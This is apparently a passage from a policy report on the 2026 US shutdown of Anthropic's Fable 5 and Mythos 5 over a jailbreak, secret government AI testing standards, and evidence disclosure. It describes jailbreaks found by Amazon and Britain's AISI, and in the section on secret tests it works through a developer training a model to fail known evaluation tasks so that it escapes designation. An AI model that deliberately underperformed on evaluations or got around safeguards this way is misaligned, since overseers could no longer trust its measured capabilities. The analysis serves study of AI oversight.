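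Anthropic has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and once advised on an international export-control agreement, read the research after Anthropic gave her a copy. She concluded that it showed ordinary defensive work, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Amazon, which could have contradicted her, declined to discuss what it had told the government. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had opened up the full cyber abilities of Mythos. If this is true, Anthropic's account is badly wrong, but CyberScoop reported that outside research had not shown it.

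### CAISI's reported verdict

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done this analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's centre for testing AI models, according to S&P Global (2026).

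CAISI's verdict is publicly known only through Anthropic, which wrote on 30 June that CAISI's researchers had tested both its old and its new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had an obvious interest in reporting this, but it would have been risky to misquote a government agency that had just helped decide its case. CAISI may not have been free to publish the results itself. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations.

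If Anthropic reported the verdict accurately, it weakens the case for the order, because the old safeguards were still in place on 12 June. But the verdict isn't conclusive, because the praise contains no numbers and safeguards that are strong in general can still fail against one technique.

Anthropic did give a number for its repair. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests, and reported that this blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Suppose it blocks exactly 99%, and that attempts are independent. An attacker who tries a hundred times would then get through at least once with probability

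**1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%**

Real attempts are not independent, and a hundred of them might attract the company's attention. Anthropic also claimed that what gets through is too vague to help an attacker. But if officials had demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, as press accounts suggested, the repair did not meet that demand. The officials either changed their minds about what was necessary or had wanted something else.

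### What officials knew on 12 June

Amazon's report was the main new evidence, and officials had little time to check it. But security researchers tested the findings before officials decided to restrict the models, according to press accounts relayed by iClarified (2026). The public doesn't know who these researchers were or whether they tried the same tasks on other models.

Officials also had earlier concerns. That spring they had approved a list of 111 organisations to use an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Other reports identified it as SK Telecom, which denies this. According to a source close to Anthropic, the company cut off a telecommunications company's access when the government asked. The *Washington Post* reported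 that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The day before the order, Senator Warner publicly described the agency's test of Mythos on classified systems.

These worries may explain why the order included Mythos 5. Officials could learn little about Mythos from a way around Fable's safeguards, because Mythos had fewer safeguards and relied on Anthropic to choose its users. The later approvals also fit this explanation. Lutnick first allowed named organisations to use Mythos, and released Fable only after Anthropic had changed its safeguards. The government may have been worried about who was using Mythos and, separately, about what the public could do with Fable, and addressed both in one letter.

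The most serious possible reason for the order is that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but this reason has the weakest public support. Semafor reported the suspicion, citing unnamed sources. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it was unclear what evidence officials had, and that Anthropic said the White House never raised the subject with it. If officials did suspect this, Anthropic was well placed to check, because it was keeping thirty days of customers' data from Fable to investigate jailbreaks. Officials might have feared exposing their source, but they could have told a few cleared employees what to look for, unless the supply-chain dispute had ended the Top Secret facility clearance Anthropic had received from the Pentagon.

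### What a written finding would have had to show

Fable's vulnerability to jailbreaks was already public. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) points out that Anthropic had disclosed, in the document published with Fable, that Britain's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

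A narrow jailbreak is weak evidence that a model is dangerous, because testers find one in almost every model. Suppose officials thought there was a 20% chance that Fable's safeguards were dangerously weak, and that testers would find a narrow jailbreak 99% of the time if the safeguards were weak and 90% of the time if they were strong. Discovering one should raise the officials' estimate only to about 22%. If testers would instead find a universal jailbreak 50% of the time with weak safeguards and 2% of the time with strong ones, discovering one should raise the estimate to about 86%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a finding had to specify whether a jailbreak was narrow or universal.

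CNAS, a Washington think tank, proposes judging a jailbreak by four criteria: how many kinds of request it works on, whether it works in long tasks as well as single exchanges, how dangerous the material it unlocks is, and how many people could obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. Officials could have published a one-page answer to all four and kept the technique in a secret annex.

They would also have had to compare Fable with other models. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two grounds for control. On one view, the government should restrict a model only if it adds substantially to what an adversary can already do. On the other, a sensitive capability is enough, even if other models have it. Anthropic's defence works against the first view but is almost irrelevant to the second. Officials never said which view they held. Sacks emphasised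 how dangerous the jailbreak was, while an administration official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. That comparison concerns what Mythos can do without safeguards, and doesn't establish whether someone using this jailbreak on Fable could do any of it.

A finding should also have explained why the order had to cover every foreign national instead of users in a few countries, and what Anthropic had to do to have it lifted. Without stated conditions for lifting the order, a company can't tell whether it has fixed the problem, and the public can't tell whether officials eased the controls because the danger had passed or because the shutdown had become embarrassing. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks". He also cited commitments from Anthropic, such as proactively detecting and addressing security risks,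 according to DW. He did not say what had changed in the evaluation.

### Acting first and explaining later

The best argument for the order is that a shutdown, unlike a cyberattack, can be reversed. Once an adversary has used a model to break into a bank or extract its methods, switching the model off achieves little. Hoefer, who does not endorse the order, thinks critics underrate this argument, because a government that waits for proof may act too late to prevent the harm.

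Anthropic had also given officials reason to worry by describing Mythos-class models as too dangerous for general release. Sacks questioned how a company that compared its model to a cyberweapon could call a jailbreak of it minor. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had paused access or moved to fix the flaw. Pausing Fable for a weekend would have hurt Anthropic's finances and, to some extent, its pride, but much less than the order did.

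On 14 June, more than a hundred security executives and researchers published an open letter asking Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to lift the controls, SC Media reported. They argued that the jailbreak allowed only secure code review, which they did not consider an offensive ability, and that defenders need such help to fix flaws before attackers find them. They described Mythos-class models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Anthropic, however, says Mythos 5 does this more effectively than any other model.

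The signatories know the work better than most officials do. But they also use these models in their jobs, and at least some relied on Anthropic's description of the evidence. AI Village, a group of security researchers that helped draft the letter, accepted in *On Fable and Export Controls* that governments have a right to regulate AI companies, but objected to the process and to the harm it expected from the order.

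Whether the shutdown is worthwhile depends on how much it lowers the chance of an attack, as well as on how much damage the attack would do. If a weekend offline costs $20 million and the attack would cost $10 billion, the shutdown only has to lower that chance by more than 0.2 percentage points. On Friday afternoon, officials could reasonably have thought it would. But if attackers can get the same help from Kimi K2.7, which they can download from a Chinese company, shutting off Fable hardly lowers the chance.

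The comparison with other models was the most useful check, and it didn't take long. Anthropic said by Friday evening that it had already made the comparison. The government could have run its own over the weekend and either confirmed the danger or eased the order on Monday. Urgency can excuse officials for acting on Friday without a written finding, but it does not explain why they had still not published one when they lifted the controls eighteen days later, or why Kessler's public explanation in July was so short.

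The letter's legal form did not require officials to rush either. Kessler said that is-informed letters do not need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. This makes the letters quicker to issue, but it also leaves out the officials most likely to ask whether another model could do the same thing. The department that issued the letter could still have consulted them afterwards.

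### What the eighteen days cost and bought

Anthropic wrote that it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using it. But they had access for less than four days and could go back to older Claude models, so few can have depended on it. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems probably lost more.

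The damage to trust may last longer. Politicians in France and Britain took the shutdown as proof that their countries depend on technology Washington can switch off, and the shutdown strengthened calls for Europe to build its own models. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, thinks they misread it. He doesn't believe the order was aimed at Europe, though he allows that it may have been either a legitimate response to a security problem or a disproportionate one. That may not reassure a French company deciding whether to build its products on an American model, since it lost access whatever the motive.

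The order could also reduce the information the government receives. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with officials about their models. Other companies that find jailbreaks might also hesitate to report them if reporting one flaw can take a partner's main product off the market.

In return, the government got the new classifier and Anthropic's agreement to give officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Some of this extended work that was already under way, but the order probably sped it up. However, the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine programming.

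It is unknown whether the shutdown prevented any attacks. The order may have stopped a China-linked group, if one was using the jailbreak. But if the jailbreak offered only what weaker models already did, the order added almost no security during those eighteen days, and its main benefits came from the negotiations.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

Two White House offices had meanwhile asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reported that this was the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. On 26 June OpenAI released the model to about twenty companies that the government had approved. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg,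 2026) reported that the White House cleared a wider release after further testing and talks, and that OpenAI scheduled it for 9 July.

The limits on OpenAI's model are some evidence against the theory that the administration was only punishing Anthropic, which its earlier supply-chain designation had encouraged. In mid-June an official had told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos would have to go through the government, and two weeks later officials applied this to OpenAI, which had much better relations with the White House. Officials still treated OpenAI more gently than Anthropic. OpenAI had been showing them the model for about a month, and because the limits came before the launch, no customer lost a service already in use.

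The stated reason had also changed. Sacks had justified the order against Anthropic by citing a specific jailbreak, but officials restricted GPT-5.6 because of its capabilities. OpenAI judged the model better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). A capability rule is easier to apply evenly, since officials can test every new model in the same way before release. But developers and customers need to know what level of capability leads to restrictions, and "Mythos-like" does not specify one.

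OpenAI described the limits as voluntary and said it did not want them to become the long-term default, because they kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders. It agreed to them two weeks after the government forced a competitor's newest models offline. In July a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next company come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

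## Unpublished government tests and standards for frontier models

Officials limited GPT-5.6 because it was "Mythos-like", although they already had instructions to define dangerous capabilities more exactly. President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the order against Anthropic. It required officials to set a threshold and test models against it. The threshold is secret. Around the start of August, the White House finished the rules for handling a model that reaches the threshold, but it has refused to release them.

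### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified "benchmarking process", a set of tests that measure a model's advanced cyber abilities, such as finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it. The Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) are responsible for the process. They must consult several other officials, including the commerce secretary, whose department contains CAISI. A May draft of the order did not list him among the officials to be consulted, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm.

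The NSA's director makes the final decision after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA and other defence officials. The text in the Federal Register is slightly unclear about what he decides. Read literally, it gives him the power to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". He presumably also decides which models have reached it, since the order names nobody else to do so. The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

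American officials previously relied on compute thresholds, which are based on how much calculation went into training a model. A developer can determine that from its own records, much as anyone could tell whether the 2022 chip rule covered Nvidia's A100, but it can't work out its model's score on tests it has never seen. The law firm Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* points out that the order does not explain how the benchmark will work.

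Developers take part through a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order sets no period between that limited release and a public launch. According to BGR, the May draft allowed up to 90 days instead of 30, and some in the industry had wanted 14.

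The trusted partners are supposed to strengthen the country's defences. A bank that gets a powerful model a month before criminals do can find the security flaws in its own systems first. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain such tools. Designation therefore delays a model for most customers and gives the trusted partners an advantage.

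The order also rules out using its section on frontier models to create a mandatory licence. A later clause preserves the authority each department already has by law, so the Commerce Department did not contradict the order ten days later when it required a licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export law. The order gives companies no enforceable rights, so if officials kept a model for 45 days, its developer would have to find another law to sue under.

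Critics doubt that developers can refuse. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. Companies were already cooperating before it existed. Google announced on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune*. But a developer might do this willingly, because the NSA's testers may find dangerous flaws that the developer's own staff missed. The consequences for the first developer that refuses would be better evidence of whether the framework is voluntary.

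### The framework and the lawsuit

On 4 August several large technology companies went to Washington to review the framework. Forlini reported that the White House had no plans to publish it and that only the invited companies would know the details. The companies that the rules would govern could therefore comment on them, but their customers and smaller competitors could not. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reported that Congress had not seen the framework either.

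Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that often sues over the use of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026) makes the organisation's case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, writing that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release their products and which customers may have them, with no outside oversight. He adds that an administration that has retaliated against AI companies before should not expect blind trust.

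Allen also claims that the process has no legal authority "of any kind". This is an overstatement if the framework is voluntary, since officials need little authority to test a model that a company lends them. They need much more if a developer has to wait for their permission. The text of the framework would help to settle whether it is voluntary or requires developers to get permission.

The White House replied that parts of the evaluation have to stay secret and that the tests could contain classified information. According to TechRadar, a spokesperson added that the White House would not necessarily publish material just because it was unclassified, which implies that not all of the material was classified.

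In September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework, the documents identifying trusted partners, the legal authority, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the administration set up with AI companies. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes an agreement between Protect Democracy and the agencies that month. If they agreed only on which records the agencies would look for, the agencies had not promised to release any.

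On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director answered that it had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and would release none of them. Its letter came with an index describing each record, which Protect Democracy posted online. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a small news site, summarises the index.

| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
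|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cyber information; internal advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | Internal and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The government's claim that the framework is classified is hard to reconcile with the August meeting. Either the companies' representatives held clearances, or officials showed them an unclassified version, which they could presumably publish. The letter warns of "grave damage" to national security, a phrase that falls between the definitions of Secret and Top Secret.

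The government also said it could not separate out anything in the 60 pages for release. But the published order already shows that the framework is voluntary, that access lasts up to 30 days and that developers help choose the trusted partners. If the seven pages repeat any of this, some of the information in them is already public.

The index reveals more about the trusted partners than the White House had. Over twelve weeks, officials sent developers at least 28 messages identifying organisations cleared to use a covered model before its release. The first is dated the day before Lutnick let some organisations return to Mythos 5 and OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a limited group, so some of the messages probably concern those models. Withholding the names is reasonable, because a criminal who knew which small utility had early access to a powerful model might try to steal its login, and customer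 lists are valuable to competitors. Neither reason applies to the criteria officials use to choose partners, which a hospital would need to know before deciding whether to apply.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons by 6 November. The government's only record on the framework's legal authority is the May draft, which contains discussions with Justice Department lawyers. Governments usually keep legal advice confidential, but they can still tell the public which law they rely on.

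### CAISI stops publishing

Until June the public could read some of the government's findings about AI models. The Biden administration created CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and put it in charge of unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. As a civilian agency, CAISI could share its results with the public and other researchers.

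About a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing while they carried out the order. The *Wall Street Journal* reported this, citing people familiar with the matter, and Hindustan Times carried the report as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued testing models internally. In May the White House had also made CAISI take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

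The halt was supposed to be temporary. The order's deadline for the benchmark and the framework passed on 1 August, but CAISI was still not publishing in November, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, carried by La Nación. Congress had started asking in August why CAISI was not publishing.

Security may have been one reason for the halt, since criminals and foreign governments can use a report on what a model can do to decide which model to steal or misuse. Bureaucratic interests may also have played a part. Some officials told the *Journal* that Cairncross wanted more say over testing, and that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

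CAISI is also small. Congress gives it $10 million a year, or about $15 million in 2026 counting half of a two-year government loan, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The Associated Press puts CAISI's annual allocation at about an eighth of the budget of AISI, its British counterpart. Transformer, which includes the loan, puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80–90 million. AISI has more than three times as many staff. A House bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, the most that budget rules then allowed.

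CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April the White House removed its new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. His replacement resigned within months, and the head of CAISI's parent agency is now acting director.

It is also unclear how much officials use CAISI's work. Kessler pointed to CAISI when legislators asked who had done the analysis behind the June order. But Transformer reports that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the decision, although it seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown.

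On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the White House was building closer ties with CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI. Two former officials said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). Critics fear that officials might soften or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Others think a closer connection to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

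Both could happen, and publication would make the first much easier to detect. If CAISI published its findings when it sent them to the White House, outsiders could compare them with what officials said later. While it publishes nothing, caveats can be dropped from a finding or added to it without outsiders noticing. At least CAISI withholds its findings on every model, so customers can't infer anything from the absence of results for a particular one. If it published only favourable results, their absence would be a bad sign.

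OpenAI has asked for CAISI to receive more money and responsibility. That is some evidence that the centre's testing is good, since a company with something to hide would be unlikely to ask for a stronger inspector. But OpenAI also had reason to prefer CAISI to security officials. Analysts told the *Journal* that developers might worry about such officials judging their models too risky and delaying them.

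### A reassurance about encryption

On 2 December the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA issued a joint statement about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and stored files private. The agencies confirmed that American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, but said these advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The statement did not identify the affected systems or give technical details, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

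The reassurance rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. It is consistent with a flaw that exposes a few organisations today, or one that might expose nearly everybody in three years. On the same day, the NSA called the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat". It urged the operators of military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to stronger encryption. Operators were to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix at once, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

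According to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, an American official told the *Wall Street Journal* that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had announced two days earlier. The official would not say which companies had made the discovery the NSA meant. Many readers probably assumed that the agencies meant Anthropic's, a method that quantum computers could use even against "post-quantum" encryption, which cryptographers designed to resist them. (Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to solve some problems far faster than ordinary machines, but none can yet break the encryption in common use.) A group that reviews such research considered the danger from Anthropic's method largely hypothetical for now.

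The NSA told operators to adopt post-quantum encryption, which would help most if the weakness were in the older methods it replaces. One of these is 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the traffic between programs on the internet. Experts had already expected quantum computers to threaten it within several years, and those the *Journal* interviewed took the warning as a sign that AI was increasing this risk. The agencies have not confirmed that inference.

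Secrecy is unusually well justified here, because if the agencies named a weak encryption method before banks had replaced it, thieves would know where to look. But upgrading protects only future messages, and the NSA has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can. If someone copied a hospital's encrypted records last year, the hospital cannot protect those copies by changing its encryption now. It needs to know whether its old method is weak before it can decide whether to warn its patients.

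Readers also have to decide how far to trust the agencies' conclusion. In its favour, the agencies wanted organisations to spend money on upgrades, which gave them more reason to exaggerate the danger than to play it down. But governments also want to prevent panic. The agencies reached their view together with the companies that had made the discoveries. With Skipjack, outside cryptographers had vouched for the secret method, so readers could at least consider who those cryptographers were.

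### Britain's institute and Washington's request

AISI cannot force developers to hand over their models either, but it publishes many of its results. According to Transformer, the documents OpenAI released with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released with Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found some too, since officials were stopping its public reports at about the same time.

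AISI's quick success in jailbreaking Fable shows how a published result can inform customers without helping attackers much. A company could use the result to judge how far to rely on Fable's safeguards. AISI did not publish the prompts it used, so criminals learned only that a skilled team could get past the safeguards, which they probably suspected already. Other laboratories would need those prompts to repeat the work, so readers still have to trust AISI's competence and honesty.

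In September American officials interrupted this arrangement. On the 22nd Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched two GPT-6 models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

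Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before releasing it on 1 September. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to that model. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. That test doesn't necessarily contradict the American official, because a policy of testing models in the United States first would still let AISI test them afterwards.

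There is a sensible argument for American testers going first, since each additional organisation with an unreleased model is another place it could be stolen from, and the United States might want to know how dangerous a model is before sharing it even with a close ally. But American testers were no longer publishing their results, so any delay to AISI's work also delayed the main government test results the public could expect to read. If the American tests took until the launch date, customers would start using the model before AISI had examined it.

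On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed the policy and that developers could again give AISI early access (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that the change followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Neither the White House nor the companies immediately commented. The public learned of the request and its reversal from press reports, mostly based on unnamed officials, so people cannot tell whether the new policy has conditions. In September AISI needed Washington's permission to get the models, though it can publish its own findings without that permission.

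### Secret questions and secret pass marks

A government that tests AI models can keep the test tasks secret and still publish the standard, just as a school can keep its exam questions secret and still publish the syllabus and the pass mark. A task might be to break into a particular copy of a company's network. The standard is everything a developer would need to know to predict the outcome: what kinds of task the testers use, how many times they run each one, how they score the results, and which score makes a model "covered".

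The case for keeping the tasks secret is very strong. Suppose a model counts as covered if it succeeds in 25% of its tasks, and that a new model can really do 30%. Its developer would prefer to avoid the designation and has seen half of the tasks. It trains the model to fail those and leaves the rest alone. The model's score is now

**0.5 × 0% + 0.5 × 30% = 15%**

The model passes comfortably and is almost as dangerous as before. If the testers had used only tasks the developer had never seen, the model would have scored about 30%. Attackers would also learn how to do the tasks from published worked solutions.

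According to the Associated Press, American safety officials crash cars into walls, share the data and set national standards. Carmakers can design for a crash test they know about, but a car that protects a dummy in that test will usually protect people in similar crashes. A model trained to fail a particular hacking task, however, may still succeed at a slightly different one.

The arguments for a secret standard are weaker, though they have some force. If officials set the threshold at the ability to break into a network defended like their own, publishing it would show foreign spies how good an attack has to be. Criminals could also look for models that score just below the threshold, since officials would not restrict who uses those models. Some people worry that developers would aim just below it too, though the standard would still work as intended if they did so by making their models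 worse at hacking in general.

A secret standard also gives large companies an advantage over small ones. A company that has submitted five models knows which ones officials designated and can estimate the threshold. A company submitting its first model has to guess or ask. Asking may involve giving the government access to an unfinished product, and a month's delay could be expensive for a company with only one product to sell. Few small companies can build frontier models today, so the disadvantage affects few of them. It will affect more as the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls, unless officials keep raising the threshold.

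Mistakes are also harder to find when tests are unpublished. Heron, the invented model, broke into the water company's replica in nine of forty trials, just over the limit of one in five. Some of that could have been luck. A model with a long-run success rate of 15% has about a 14% chance of succeeding nine or more times in forty trials. A developer that knew the limit and the number of trials could ask for another two hundred. If officials told it only that its model was covered, it would not know how close the result was.

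Testers can also score the right tasks in the wrong way. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that testers used to check only an AI agent's final answer. An agent that booked the right flight would pass even if it had made a huge mistake along the way. In a hacking test, a scoring program might count a success when the model had only found a password left in the test files. Engineers outside the government could spot this kind of flaw without seeing the tasks if they knew how the scoring worked.

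The 40-bit limit on exported encryption in the 1990s shows the benefits and drawbacks of publishing a standard. Software companies could design for it, and outsiders could test how little protection it gave. Foreign governments could also use it to guess roughly what the NSA could break. The United States accepted this for years while keeping the agency's actual methods secret.

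## The case for and against publishing the evidence

The American government published a series of secret findings before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but it has published almost nothing about Fable 5 or its own tests of other frontier models. There are good arguments for both secrecy and publication, but each relies on premises that are true of only some kinds of evidence.

### Why officials keep evidence secret

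The most common reason for withholding evidence is to protect sources and methods. This assumes that a rival can work out from the published text where the information came from, and that the government will need the same source again. Both are true of a report that only one agent or one tapped telephone could have supplied. If the government publishes that report, it loses every later warning from the source, and the agent may be killed. But many facts have several possible sources. If a commercial satellite can photograph a missile base, a government that announces the base reveals little about its own satellites. Officials can also wait until an agent is safe, or publish their conclusion and their doubts without the reports behind them. These remedies work less well for evidence about intent, because usually few people know what a leader plans.

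Published evidence can also help attackers if they don't already have the details and would gain more from them than defenders would. A working jailbreak meets both conditions until the developer fixes the model, while a test result such as nine successes in forty trials meets neither. Pistillo and Stix, who want developers to report dangerous abilities to government institutes before releasing a model, cite a warning from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that greater transparency can create hazards in high-risk fields. Officials can often deal with this by delaying publication. Security researchers commonly give a software company about ninety days to fix a flaw before describing it publicly. Delay doesn't help when nobody can fix the flaw, as with an open AI model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

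A rival can also learn from a published assessment how much the government knows, even if the assessment exposes no source. If American officials list the Chinese data centres that worry them, China learns which ones the officials have missed. This is a reason against publishing if the rival would respond by hiding more. Sometimes the rival does what the government wants instead, as when a smuggler stops because he learns that the police are watching.

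Finally, publication takes time. Agencies have to review the text line by line, and allies who supplied some of the information have to agree to its release. When an attack may be imminent, officials have a good reason to act before publishing, as they did with Fable, but that reason no longer applies once the emergency ends.

Most replies to these arguments recommend publishing part of the evidence. But an official who chooses which part to publish can choose the alarming part, as happened with the 2002 white paper on Iraq. A partial release therefore needs a rule about what officials may leave out, such as a requirement to publish the known doubts about every claim they release.

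### What outsiders can do with the evidence

Outsiders can find mistakes that insiders miss. Suppose an assessment contains an error that any one competent reader has a 10% chance of noticing. Three cleared reviewers would have a 27% chance of catching it (1 − 0.9³), and twenty outside readers would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰). This assumes that the readers judge independently, which they often don't. Other major intelligence services, for example, shared the American mistake about Iraq's weapons. Outsiders without the background will also report many errors that aren't errors, as officials can point out, but reviewing mistaken criticism is much less expensive than buying the wrong missiles.

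Another argument for publishing is that citizens can't consent to a policy without knowing the reasons for it. The best reply is that citizens elect representatives to read secret files for them. This works only if the representatives get the files and can use what they learn. Neither the Iraq estimate nor Rubio's memo about Megaspeed met both conditions. Some debates may not need the secret files at all. The members of the 1996 encryption committee who had security clearances reached that conclusion about their own debate.

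One argument for publishing the evidence is that it lets the accused company respond. This argument is strong when the dispute is about the company's own product, because its engineers know things the government doesn't. It is much weaker when officials suspect the company of hiding something, because a chip smuggler who reads the evidence learns which records to destroy. Officials can also show the evidence to the company privately, so the argument supports disclosing it to the company more than publishing it.

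Allies and rivals need to know whether a government fears a real danger or wants a pretext. A French company that lost access to Fable couldn't tell whether Washington had found a serious flaw or was showing its power. Publishing the evidence helps only if a government that wanted a pretext could not produce the same evidence. A photograph of a missile base that others can also photograph meets this condition fairly well, but an official's description of a secret telephone call hardly does.

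### The warnings about Ukraine

In the autumn of 2021, American and British intelligence agencies concluded that Russia might be preparing to invade Ukraine. Russia did little to hide its troop buildup near the border, but The Intercept (2022) reported that American intelligence had difficulty determining Vladimir Putin's intentions. Several former intelligence officials doubted that the United States could read Putin's own communications. They thought American intelligence had probably intercepted messages among other Russian officials, since Putin's orders for such a large operation had to reach more and more people.

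President Biden sent CIA director William Burns to warn Putin that an invasion would bring severe sanctions, according to NDTV. American and British officials then began to release some of what they knew.

| Date | What officials said | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2021 | Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, perhaps early in 2022 | Many of the troops' positions, from commercial satellite images |
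| 14 January 2022 | Russia had sent operatives to stage an attack on its own proxy forces as a pretext | Almost nothing |
| 22 January | Moscow wanted to install a pro-Russian leader in Kyiv (from Britain, which named a former member of parliament) | Little; the man denied it |
| 3 February | Russia planned to film a fake Ukrainian attack, with actors and corpses | Almost nothing |
| 18 February | Biden was "convinced" that Putin had decided to invade | Only whether the invasion came |

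On 3 February a reporter pressed the State Department's spokesman for evidence of the planned film. The spokesman answered, in effect, that his statement was the evidence. If he had released a recording, Russia might have learned whose telephone was insecure.

The invasion began on 24 February, so the main warning was right, but many of the people it was meant for had not believed it. Taipei Times' *THE PHONE CALL* (2026), based on interviews with more than 100 insiders, describes the disbelief of European intelligence services as a more profound failure than any American or British one. The head of the French armed forces later said his analysts had thought that Russia would lose too much by conquering Ukraine and had other options. American analysts had made much the same mistake about Khrushchev and Cuba in 1962. Memories of Iraq also made American claims easier to dismiss.

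Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, worried about causing panic. On 22 February his security council considered martial law, which would have made it easier to move troops to defend Kyiv and the south. According to prm.ua's *How Zelenskyy prepared for war*, parliament approved only a mild state of emergency. His choice was hard because months of public alarm would have damaged Ukraine's economy even if Russia had never attacked.

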